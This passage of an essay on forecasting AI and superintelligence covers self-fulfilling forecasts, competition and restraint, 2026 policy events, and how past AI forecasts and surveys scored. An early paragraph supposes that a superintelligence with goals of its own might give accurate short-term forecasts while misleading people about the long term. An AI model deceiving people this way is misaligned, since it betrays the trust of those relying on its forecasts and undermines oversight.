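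Faster discovery would make other things harder to predict, since it would keep adding options that no earlier forecaster had considered. Conflict between minds of similar ability would also make prediction harder. The effect of superintelligences on prediction therefore depends on how many there are and what people know about their goals. One with a known goal and no rivals might make the far future more predictable than it is today, while a dozen evenly matched rivals with unknown goals could make it hard to foresee next month.

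A superintelligence might come to predict people much better than they could predict it, because it could study an enormous record of human behaviour while they would have only a short record of its behaviour. People could ask it for forecasts. They already rely on weather models whose calculations they could never do by hand, because they can compare each forecast with the weather that follows. They could check a superintelligence's forecasts for next week in the same way. But a system with goals of its own might have reasons to mislead people about the next century, and accurate forecasts for next week would not rule that out.

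## Human decisions and forecasts that change their own outcome

For now, people decide how AI develops, and they can react to forecasts about it. Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast that AI will cause a disaster might change the outcome by leading a government to prevent it. Anyone who publishes a forecast about AI therefore has to predict both what the technology will be able to do and how people will respond to the forecast.

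### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) describes a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails within two days. Whoever started the rumour can then cite the failure as proof of having been right. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make the belief come true.

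Merton called the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy a "suicidal prophecy", one that fails to come true because it changes people's behaviour. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that traffic forecasts can have this effect. If an app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to that road and fill it.

A forecast about AI could help bring about what it predicts or help prevent it. A prediction that AI will soon be immensely valuable attracts the money and researchers needed to build it, while a prediction of disaster may lead companies to take precautions that prevent it. A single forecast could have both effects if it frightens one company into caution and persuades its rival to hurry.

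### How a public forecast can still be correct

In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. If the forecaster allowed for this, people would react to the corrected forecast instead, and so on without end. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) showed that a forecaster could solve this problem by finding a figure that remains correct after people have reacted to it. Herbert Simon reached the same result for election forecasts that year.

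Suppose that, if nobody publishes a forecast, the chance of a serious AI accident within five years is 80 per cent. Suppose also that each percentage point in a published forecast makes companies careful enough to lower the chance by 0.6 points. If the forecast is p, the real chance becomes

R(p) = 80 − 0.6p

A forecast of 80 per cent lowers the chance to 32 per cent. Correcting the forecast to 32 raises the chance to about 61, and correcting it to 61 lowers the chance to about 43. But a forecast of 50 per cent produces a chance of exactly 50 per cent. Mathematicians call this a fixed point, the solution of p = 80 − 0.6p.

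A fixed point, meaning a forecast that equals the outcome it produces, always exists if the outcome stays between 0 and 100 and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. A forecast of 0 cannot be too high and a forecast of 100 cannot be too low, so some forecast from 0 to 100 must equal its outcome.

This guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster must know R to calculate it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast. If companies respond only half as strongly as expected, publishing 50 per cent leaves the real chance at 65 per cent, and the correct forecast would have been about 62 per cent. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not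 exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

Governments often respond to forecasts abruptly rather than gradually. Suppose officials impose strict controls if the published chance of an accident is 50 per cent or more, and otherwise do nothing. The real chance is 20 per cent with controls and 80 per cent without them, so no single published figure can be correct. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can still be right on average, even without knowing how people will react, by learning from repeated forecasts and choosing partly at random. In this example, the forecaster could toss a coin to choose between 49.9 and 50 per cent. The average forecast would almost equal the average outcome of 50 per cent, although each forecast would be off by about 30 percentage points. This method is little help in predicting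 the first superintelligence, because it relies on repeated forecasts and the first arrival can happen only once.

Perdomo also shows that accurate forecasts may be undesirable. In the first example, publishing a forecast of 80 per cent is badly wrong but cuts the chance of an accident to 32 per cent, whereas publishing the correct forecast of 50 per cent leaves it at 50. Exaggeration is still not a good policy, because people would eventually stop believing the forecaster.

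### Whether competition makes a singularity inevitable

Vinge thought that competition would bring about a singularity if one was possible, and argued that a law against building superhuman machines "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also argued that built-in rules strict enough to make the machines safe would make them less capable, so competition would favour more dangerous versions.

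Fisher and Severini agree that the competitive pressure is immense, but argue that the belief that human-level AI is inevitable helps create it. A company or government that is sure somebody will soon build such AI has a strong reason to build it first. If human-level AI becomes inevitable, they write, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Merton gave war as an example of the same process. Two countries that both think war is inevitable arm in response to each other, and eventually they fight.

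Suppose, for example, that two of ten AI companies will race to build superintelligence whatever happens and two will never race. The other six will race only if they expect more than half of the ten to do so. A forecast that eight companies will race comes true if everyone believes it, and so does a forecast that only two will. So even if a predicted race takes place, it may not have been inevitable.

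Fisher and Severini do not measure how much of the actual race comes from the belief that superintelligence is inevitable. Companies would have a reason to compete for ordinary profits even if none of them believed it. The belief would also be hard to give up, because each competitor would have to trust that its rivals had given it up too.

Past attempts to restrain technologies give some support to both sides. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but more than sixty years later only nine have them. His warning may have been partly self-defeating, since such fears led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, or his estimate may have been too high. Either way, many countries did without a weapon that offered a large military advantage. But Vinge's claim holds even if only one builder goes ahead, and nobody stopped the United States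 from building the first atomic bomb.

Biology has examples of both successful and failed restraint. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain gene-splicing experiments, and researchers largely complied until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules the following February. The field was small and had hardly any commercial products to lose. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing it.

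These cases suggest that restraint can work when few groups can build something and others can check what they are doing. The most advanced AI now needs large data centres and chips from very few manufacturers, which makes checking easier, but better algorithms could reduce that need and are much easier to hide. Even if Vinge was right that somebody would eventually build superintelligence, a ten- or twenty-year delay would matter a great deal to a forecast of the date. He also wrote that "even the largest avalanche is triggered by small things", and accepted that people could influence how it began.

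### Decisions in 2026 that no capability trend contained

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers could use them again from 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the episode, and *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) mentions that the government pulled one of the models, Claude Fable 5. An executive order in June had called only for voluntary government access to new models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement, so official policy was a poor guide to what officials would do.

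The withdrawal probably had little effect on the growth of AI capability. It lasted 19 days, about a sixth of METR's latest doubling time, and taking a model away from customers does not erase what its developer has learned. But even with an accurate capability curve, someone forecasting which models people would be using in late June would have been wrong.

A US rule on AI chips could have a larger effect. Chinese companies had been using advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Since 19 November, chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have required a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to chips in overseas data centres,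 according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). The US had restricted chip exports to China since 2022, so forecasters could reasonably have expected tighter rules at some point, but they could not have predicted the timing from Moonshot's past releases.

AI companies have also begun to slow themselves down. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly, so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* argued that the chance of disaster depends on what developers and governments do, and so is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training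 for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a six-week delay lowers the time horizon on a given date by about a quarter, which is well within METR's margin of error for the best models.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on improving future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could become longer over time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the promise almost laughably inadequate. He supposes that recursive self-improvement would need six more generations of Claude to reach the level that worries him, in which case the waits would add only 12 weeks in total.

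He is right that this is a short delay, but a fixed wait matters more as AI development speeds up. It adds at most 8 per cent to a generation time of six months, but could double a generation time of two weeks. If every developer had to observe the wait, and improvements could come only through new models, it would also rule out the ever-shorter cycles that a finite-time singularity requires. Neither condition holds at present, because Anthropic's promise does not bind its rivals and its older models can continue doing research during the wait.

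### Altman's case for keeping the future predictable

Altman has also come to support limits. In 2021 he called the future that technology would bring "unstoppable" (quoted by Fisher and Severini). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, of 30 November 2026, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved.

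In an interview released on 6 December, Sam Altman said that humanity was on the eve of the singularity. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reports that he wanted AI companies to agree on common limits to how fast AI can improve itself. According to Sanders, he wanted limits partly so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". He also said that he was not highly confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people.

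Vinge treated unpredictability as a consequence of superintelligence, whereas Altman treats it as something people can choose to avoid. Limiting the pace of progress would let forecasters see further ahead than they otherwise could. Suppose they can foresee the effects of about ten years' progress at today's pace. If progress becomes ten times faster, they can see only one year ahead, but if a limit holds it to twice today's pace, they can see five. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between predicting well by learning how the world works and doing so by steering it towards the prediction, and Altman's limits would be a form of steering.

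The proposal would be hard to put into practice. A limit on how much smarter AI can become than people would require an agreed measure of intelligence, which nobody has. A limit on speed would be easier to check, for example through waiting periods or caps on computing power, but it would have to cover competitors who might gain by breaking it. Altman's forecasts also show that he thinks people can foresee little without such limits, since he would not make a confident prediction even about 2029.

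### Planning without a reliable forecast

People can prepare for an event without knowing its date, as they do when they insure a house. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, considers what people should prepare for if AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days.

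The paper argues that people should prepare for some problems now, in addition to working on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. Some of these problems may arrive before an aligned superintelligence can help. For example, a small group might use less advanced AI to take over a country, and would then control any superintelligence built there later. Other problems can be left to superintelligence. There is little point, for instance, in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find much faster.

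Institutions move slowly, which is another reason to start early. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that governments discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years before agreeing to start developing rules for them. Experts now have two more years to draft the text.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The paper suggests that the United States and China could promise to share the benefits of superintelligence, whichever builds it first. Suppose they agree on an 80–20 split in the winner's favour, and each values a share of the benefits by its square root, so extra wealth matters less to a country that already has a lot. A country certain to win would value the whole at 1 and an 80 per cent share at 0.89, so it would refuse. If each country has an even chance of winning, the deal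 is worth about 0.67 to each, compared with 0.5 for winner takes all, so both have reason to agree.

Governments could also prepare to act on a signal instead of a date. The paper's example is AI automating half of the work of machine learning researchers. Governments would not have to predict when that will happen, but companies close to the threshold would have a reason to understate how much they have automated.

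A good objection is that deciding which preparations can wait requires forecasting the order in which technologies will arrive. Altman said in December that the order of coming inventions would probably be "very unpredictable". The paper predicts that advanced nanotechnology will come late and argues that preparing for it now has limited value. Waiting would be a serious mistake if it came early. The paper also suggests that faster progress in algorithms now might make a later explosion gentler, by leaving less room for software to improve. If that is wrong, speeding up algorithmic progress would only bring the danger closer.

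The objection applies less to measures that would help in almost any order of events, such as training officials to use AI and making it easier for governments to get good advice quickly. These measures are useful even if an intelligence explosion never happens, so the case for starting them now does not depend on predicting one.

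## How past forecasts of AI have fared

Some preparations for transformative AI make sense whenever it arrives, but others make sense only if it is fairly close. How much to trust a forecast of its arrival depends partly on how accurate earlier forecasts were. Recent forecasters mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do, while some of the best-known predictions about jobs expected AI to affect them much sooner than it did.

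### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires a resolution criterion, a test agreed in advance for whether the forecast came true. Vinge mentioned the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years. If somebody renews a prediction of superhuman machines "within thirty years" every year, the deadline never arrives, so Vinge gave calendar dates.

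Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, is so hard to define that organisers of forecasts sometimes appoint a judge to decide whether it exists. One question described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* asks whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave this a 1 per cent chance, and AI specialists gave it 9 per cent.

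A single outcome can't show that a probability was wrong, unless the probability was 0 or 100 per cent. Over many forecasts, one can check calibration, meaning whether events given a 70 per cent chance, for example, happen about 70 per cent of the time. But if it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

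The Brier score also rewards telling the days apart. For one forecast it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50 per cent earns 0.25. The forecaster who always says 30 per cent averages 0.21. One who says 90 per cent on a quarter of days and 10 per cent on the rest, and is right about how often it rains on each kind of day, averages 0.09. The score also gives no reason to exaggerate. Someone who believes the chance is q but announces p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q.

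In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. AI specialists gave an 8.6 per cent chance. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so the Brier scores are 0.977² = 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.914² = 0.84 for the specialists, both close to the worst possible score of 1. If none had done so by the end of 2025, the scores would have been 0.0005 and 0.007, both excellent.

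Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive are much harder to learn from. Until it arrives, every forecast whose date has passed will have failed, whether superintelligence is one year away, a century away or impossible. The failures are also not independent. Ten failed forecasts based on the same hardware trend provide little more evidence than one.

### The dates of Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

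| Forecast | What it assumed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, within the twentieth century | People could build the first one within 35 years | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence, with surprise if before 2005 or after 2030 | Computer hardware would keep improving, and intelligence would follow | Open |
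| Kurzweil: AI matches people at everything by 2029 | New technologies would keep replacing exhausted ones on schedule | Open |
| Kurzweil: human intelligence multiplied a billionfold by 2045 | The same, and people would merge with AI | Open |

Good's predicted date was wrong, but how poorly his forecast scores depends on the probability he meant by "more probable than not". At 51 per cent, his Brier score would be 0.26, barely worse than the 0.25 for a coin toss. At 95 per cent, it would be 0.90. The missed date does not affect his argument for an intelligence explosion, which concerns what happens after somebody builds the first ultraintelligent machine.

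Vinge first predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years, meaning by 2023, and then gave the looser range of 2005 to 2030. The first prediction failed, but the range has four years to run, and he was right that nothing of the kind would happen before 2005. His range is close to Moravec's estimate that computers would equal the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, which most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted. But the hardware trend Vinge relied on didn't measure progress in software, which he thought would be the difficult part and expected to involve "lots of false starts".

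It may never be clear whether Vernor Vinge's prediction of superhuman intelligence came true on time, because he counted people closely linked to computers as a possible form of it. In 1993 he thought that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. On a generous reading, then, superhuman intelligence existed before 2005, the earliest he expected it.

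Kurzweil's prediction that AI will match people by 2029 looks much less eccentric than it once did. In 2016 the typical AI researcher expected AI to outperform people at all tasks in 2061, more than thirty years after Kurzweil's date. If his prediction comes true, it will be one impressive success, but it won't establish that a single law holds from early chemistry to computer chips. His prediction that intelligence will have multiplied a billionfold by 2045 is a weaker forecast, because there is no agreed way to tell whether that has happened.

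### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a better test in 2022. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, it put 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics to 169 superforecasters and specialists. The institute later scored the first 38 questions with known answers, four of which concerned AI's performance on tests.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI specialists |
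|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Language models improved at all four kinds of task for much the same reasons, so these results are closer to one big surprise than to four. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' estimates would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 of all four happening, and the specialists' estimates a chance of about 1 in 500.

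The specialists did better on AI, but not necessarily because they understood it better. Climate specialists were also more optimistic about their own field than superforecasters were, and there the optimism made their forecasts less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the field is moving fast. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

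Individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change and extending the current trend. The institute notes that the questions favored these rules, because many were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend. The forecasters who were most accurate about the next few years were about as worried about catastrophe by 2100 as those who were least accurate.

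### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys usually ask about events too distant to score, but repeated surveys show how opinion changes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Their combined answers implied a 10 per cent chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. In a 2022 survey of 738 researchers, the 50 per cent date was 2060. That date had moved by one year since a 2016 survey, then became 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys, which probably explains much of the shift.

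The median forecast date on Metaculus for the first general AI system shifted even more, from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025).

The wording of a question can change forecasts more than a year of news does. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median answer was more than 69 years later than the one for every task. This makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that were better than people at every task could do every job. The gap is also about five times as large as the 13-year shift, which makes that shift less impressive.

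The headline dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Respondents typically give three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts must then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

### Grading "AI 2027"

The most closely watched recent forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a month-by-month story of how AI might automate AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. It was published in April 2025 and includes many figures so that readers can check the forecast against events.

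The group's modal, or single most likely, year for superhuman AI was 2027, but their median dates were later. Many readers took 2027 as the date by which the group expected superhuman AI. A forecaster might give 2027 an 18 per cent chance, 2028 14 per cent, 2029 11 per cent and 2030 9 per cent, with the rest spread over later years. The mode is then 2027 but the median is 2030, and the forecaster sees an 82 per cent chance that superhuman AI will not arrive in 2027.

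In February 2026 two of the scenario's authors graded its predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They raised the figure to about 75 per cent in July. The results for 2025 varied a great deal:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario had the best score rising from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5.
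- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation was $500 billion in October, a level that the scenario's leading companies reached in June.
- Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of the group's central model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve it had published, which contained an error.

The overall grade was 58 to 66 per cent when averaged over categories, but treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The group graded its own work, though it published every prediction and result, so anyone can check the calculations. Even the lowest figure is a good result for such an extreme scenario, and a forecast of almost no progress would have done far worse.

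### Errors about capability and errors about effects

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, the public, AI researchers and he himself had mostly underestimated progress. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. It scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

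Mathematics produced the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a more optimistic median forecast from its experts, who gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. A quarter of the panel put the chance at 30 per cent or lower. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

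He blames two habits for his early errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also thought of test scores in percentage points. If low scores grow exponentially, going from 2 to 4 per cent takes as long as going from 10 to 20, so a test on which AI scores very low may be only a few doublings from a high mark.

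Predictions about work often went wrong in the opposite direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that grades prominent predictions, had settled five by September. The only correct one was a capability forecast, the Olympiad gold medal. Three of the four failures were about work: that radiologists would soon be obsolete, that AI would write 90 per cent of code in 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are weak evidence about forecasters in general.

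Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, but they underestimated AI's capabilities and how much people would use and pay for it. They expected AI to assist with about 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7 per cent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two passed $100 billion in July. Overestimates of the effect on jobs came mainly from a few prominent people, perhaps because they inferred what would happen to an occupation from what a system could do in a demonstration.

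### Where forecasters stand in late 2026

Forecasts for the next few years now differ more than at almost any earlier time. In November, the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", published its latest forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The forecasters all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development much. Roughly, this means a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. According to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

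The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives dates two decades later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the institute asked the panel in April and May when a commercially available system could outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 per cent of their tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question resolves when most of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

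| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Institute's experts | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Institute's superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

The last two rows assume that it happens before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying these suggests a 20 per cent chance by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050, with even odds only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because medians from different questions don't combine exactly.

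Differences in the milestones explain only part of the gap, and the two groups also disagree about how fast AI will improve. The panel's system has to be on sale, affordable and widely recognised, which could take some years after a laboratory first built it. But the AI Futures Project's second milestone requires more ability, since the AI must beat top experts and not just very good professionals.

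They also had different evidence, because the panel answered six months earlier. In April its experts and superforecasters expected the longest time horizon at 80 per cent reliability to rise from an hour and a half to about three and a half hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the poll closed, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes. The median expert thought the horizon would not reach eight hours until 2030. If it also doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached eight hours in October 2026.

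Experts on the panel gave, on average, a 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture, which is close to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. That is higher than the 20 per cent implied for AGI by 2039, so some of them evidently think AI could transform society before it can do nearly every desk job.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. The group estimated from the report that AI was speeding up the company's progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, which the "AI 2027" scenario had expected five months later. The group's most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

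The group then made several new forecasts by simple extrapolation, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. It also reran its old model and kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure. Half of these had a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. This second method deserves less trust, because if a model gave almost no chance to what actually happened, its structure may be wrong, and the few simulations that match may do so for the wrong reasons. When the group also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May, the median date moved later. Most of the extrapolations rely on data from one company, some of it self-reported, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

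### What the revisions show

A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month should raise it today. Sensible revisions therefore average out to zero, and nobody can tell beforehand which way the next one will go. There is also a limit on their size. If a forecaster starts with a probability p and revises it until the outcome is known, the squares of all the revisions should add up, on average, to

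p(1 − p)

If a forecaster starts at 50 per cent and updates rationally, the squared changes in their probability should add up to no more than 0.25 on average. Twenty-five revisions of ten percentage points reach that total, while revisions of thirty points every quarter exceed it in nine months. One forecast that moves this much could be bad luck, but a forecaster whose forecasts regularly do so is overreacting to news.

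By the first test, researchers and Metaculus users look slow to learn. Their predicted dates for AGI have mostly moved earlier, although the passage of time alone should push them later. If the chance of AGI were the same every year, each year without it would make the median date a year later. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) likewise thinks people should have made many of November's revisions months before. He still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and he worries that some forecasters are now overreacting. The evidence for slow learning isn't conclusive, because there have been only a handful of separate revisions, and three in a row would go the same way by chance a quarter of the time.

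The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions, as a forecaster should. By early 2026, they were later than when it published the scenario. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder", AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The August forecasts barely changed. The November revision followed new and relevant evidence, so it looks like real learning, but the August model was also overconfident.

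Its difficulties suggest that part of the problem lies in what is being forecast. The earlier model relied on time horizons, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. Reasonable people also disagree about whether the trend will accelerate, and small differences in acceleration lead to very different dates. More forecasting skill can't remove that uncertainty, but it can make people state it honestly, which for most would mean giving a much wider range of dates than they usually do.

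The AI Futures Project's forecasts can soon be tested. Suppose one person gives a 50 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, and another gives 5 per cent. If it happens, the result favours the first person's forecast by ten to one, but if it doesn't, the result favours the second's by less than two to one. If 2027 ends without such AI, that would therefore be only weak evidence against the shorter forecasts. It would be weaker still if companies had deliberately slowed down, since the forecasters assumed that they wouldn't.
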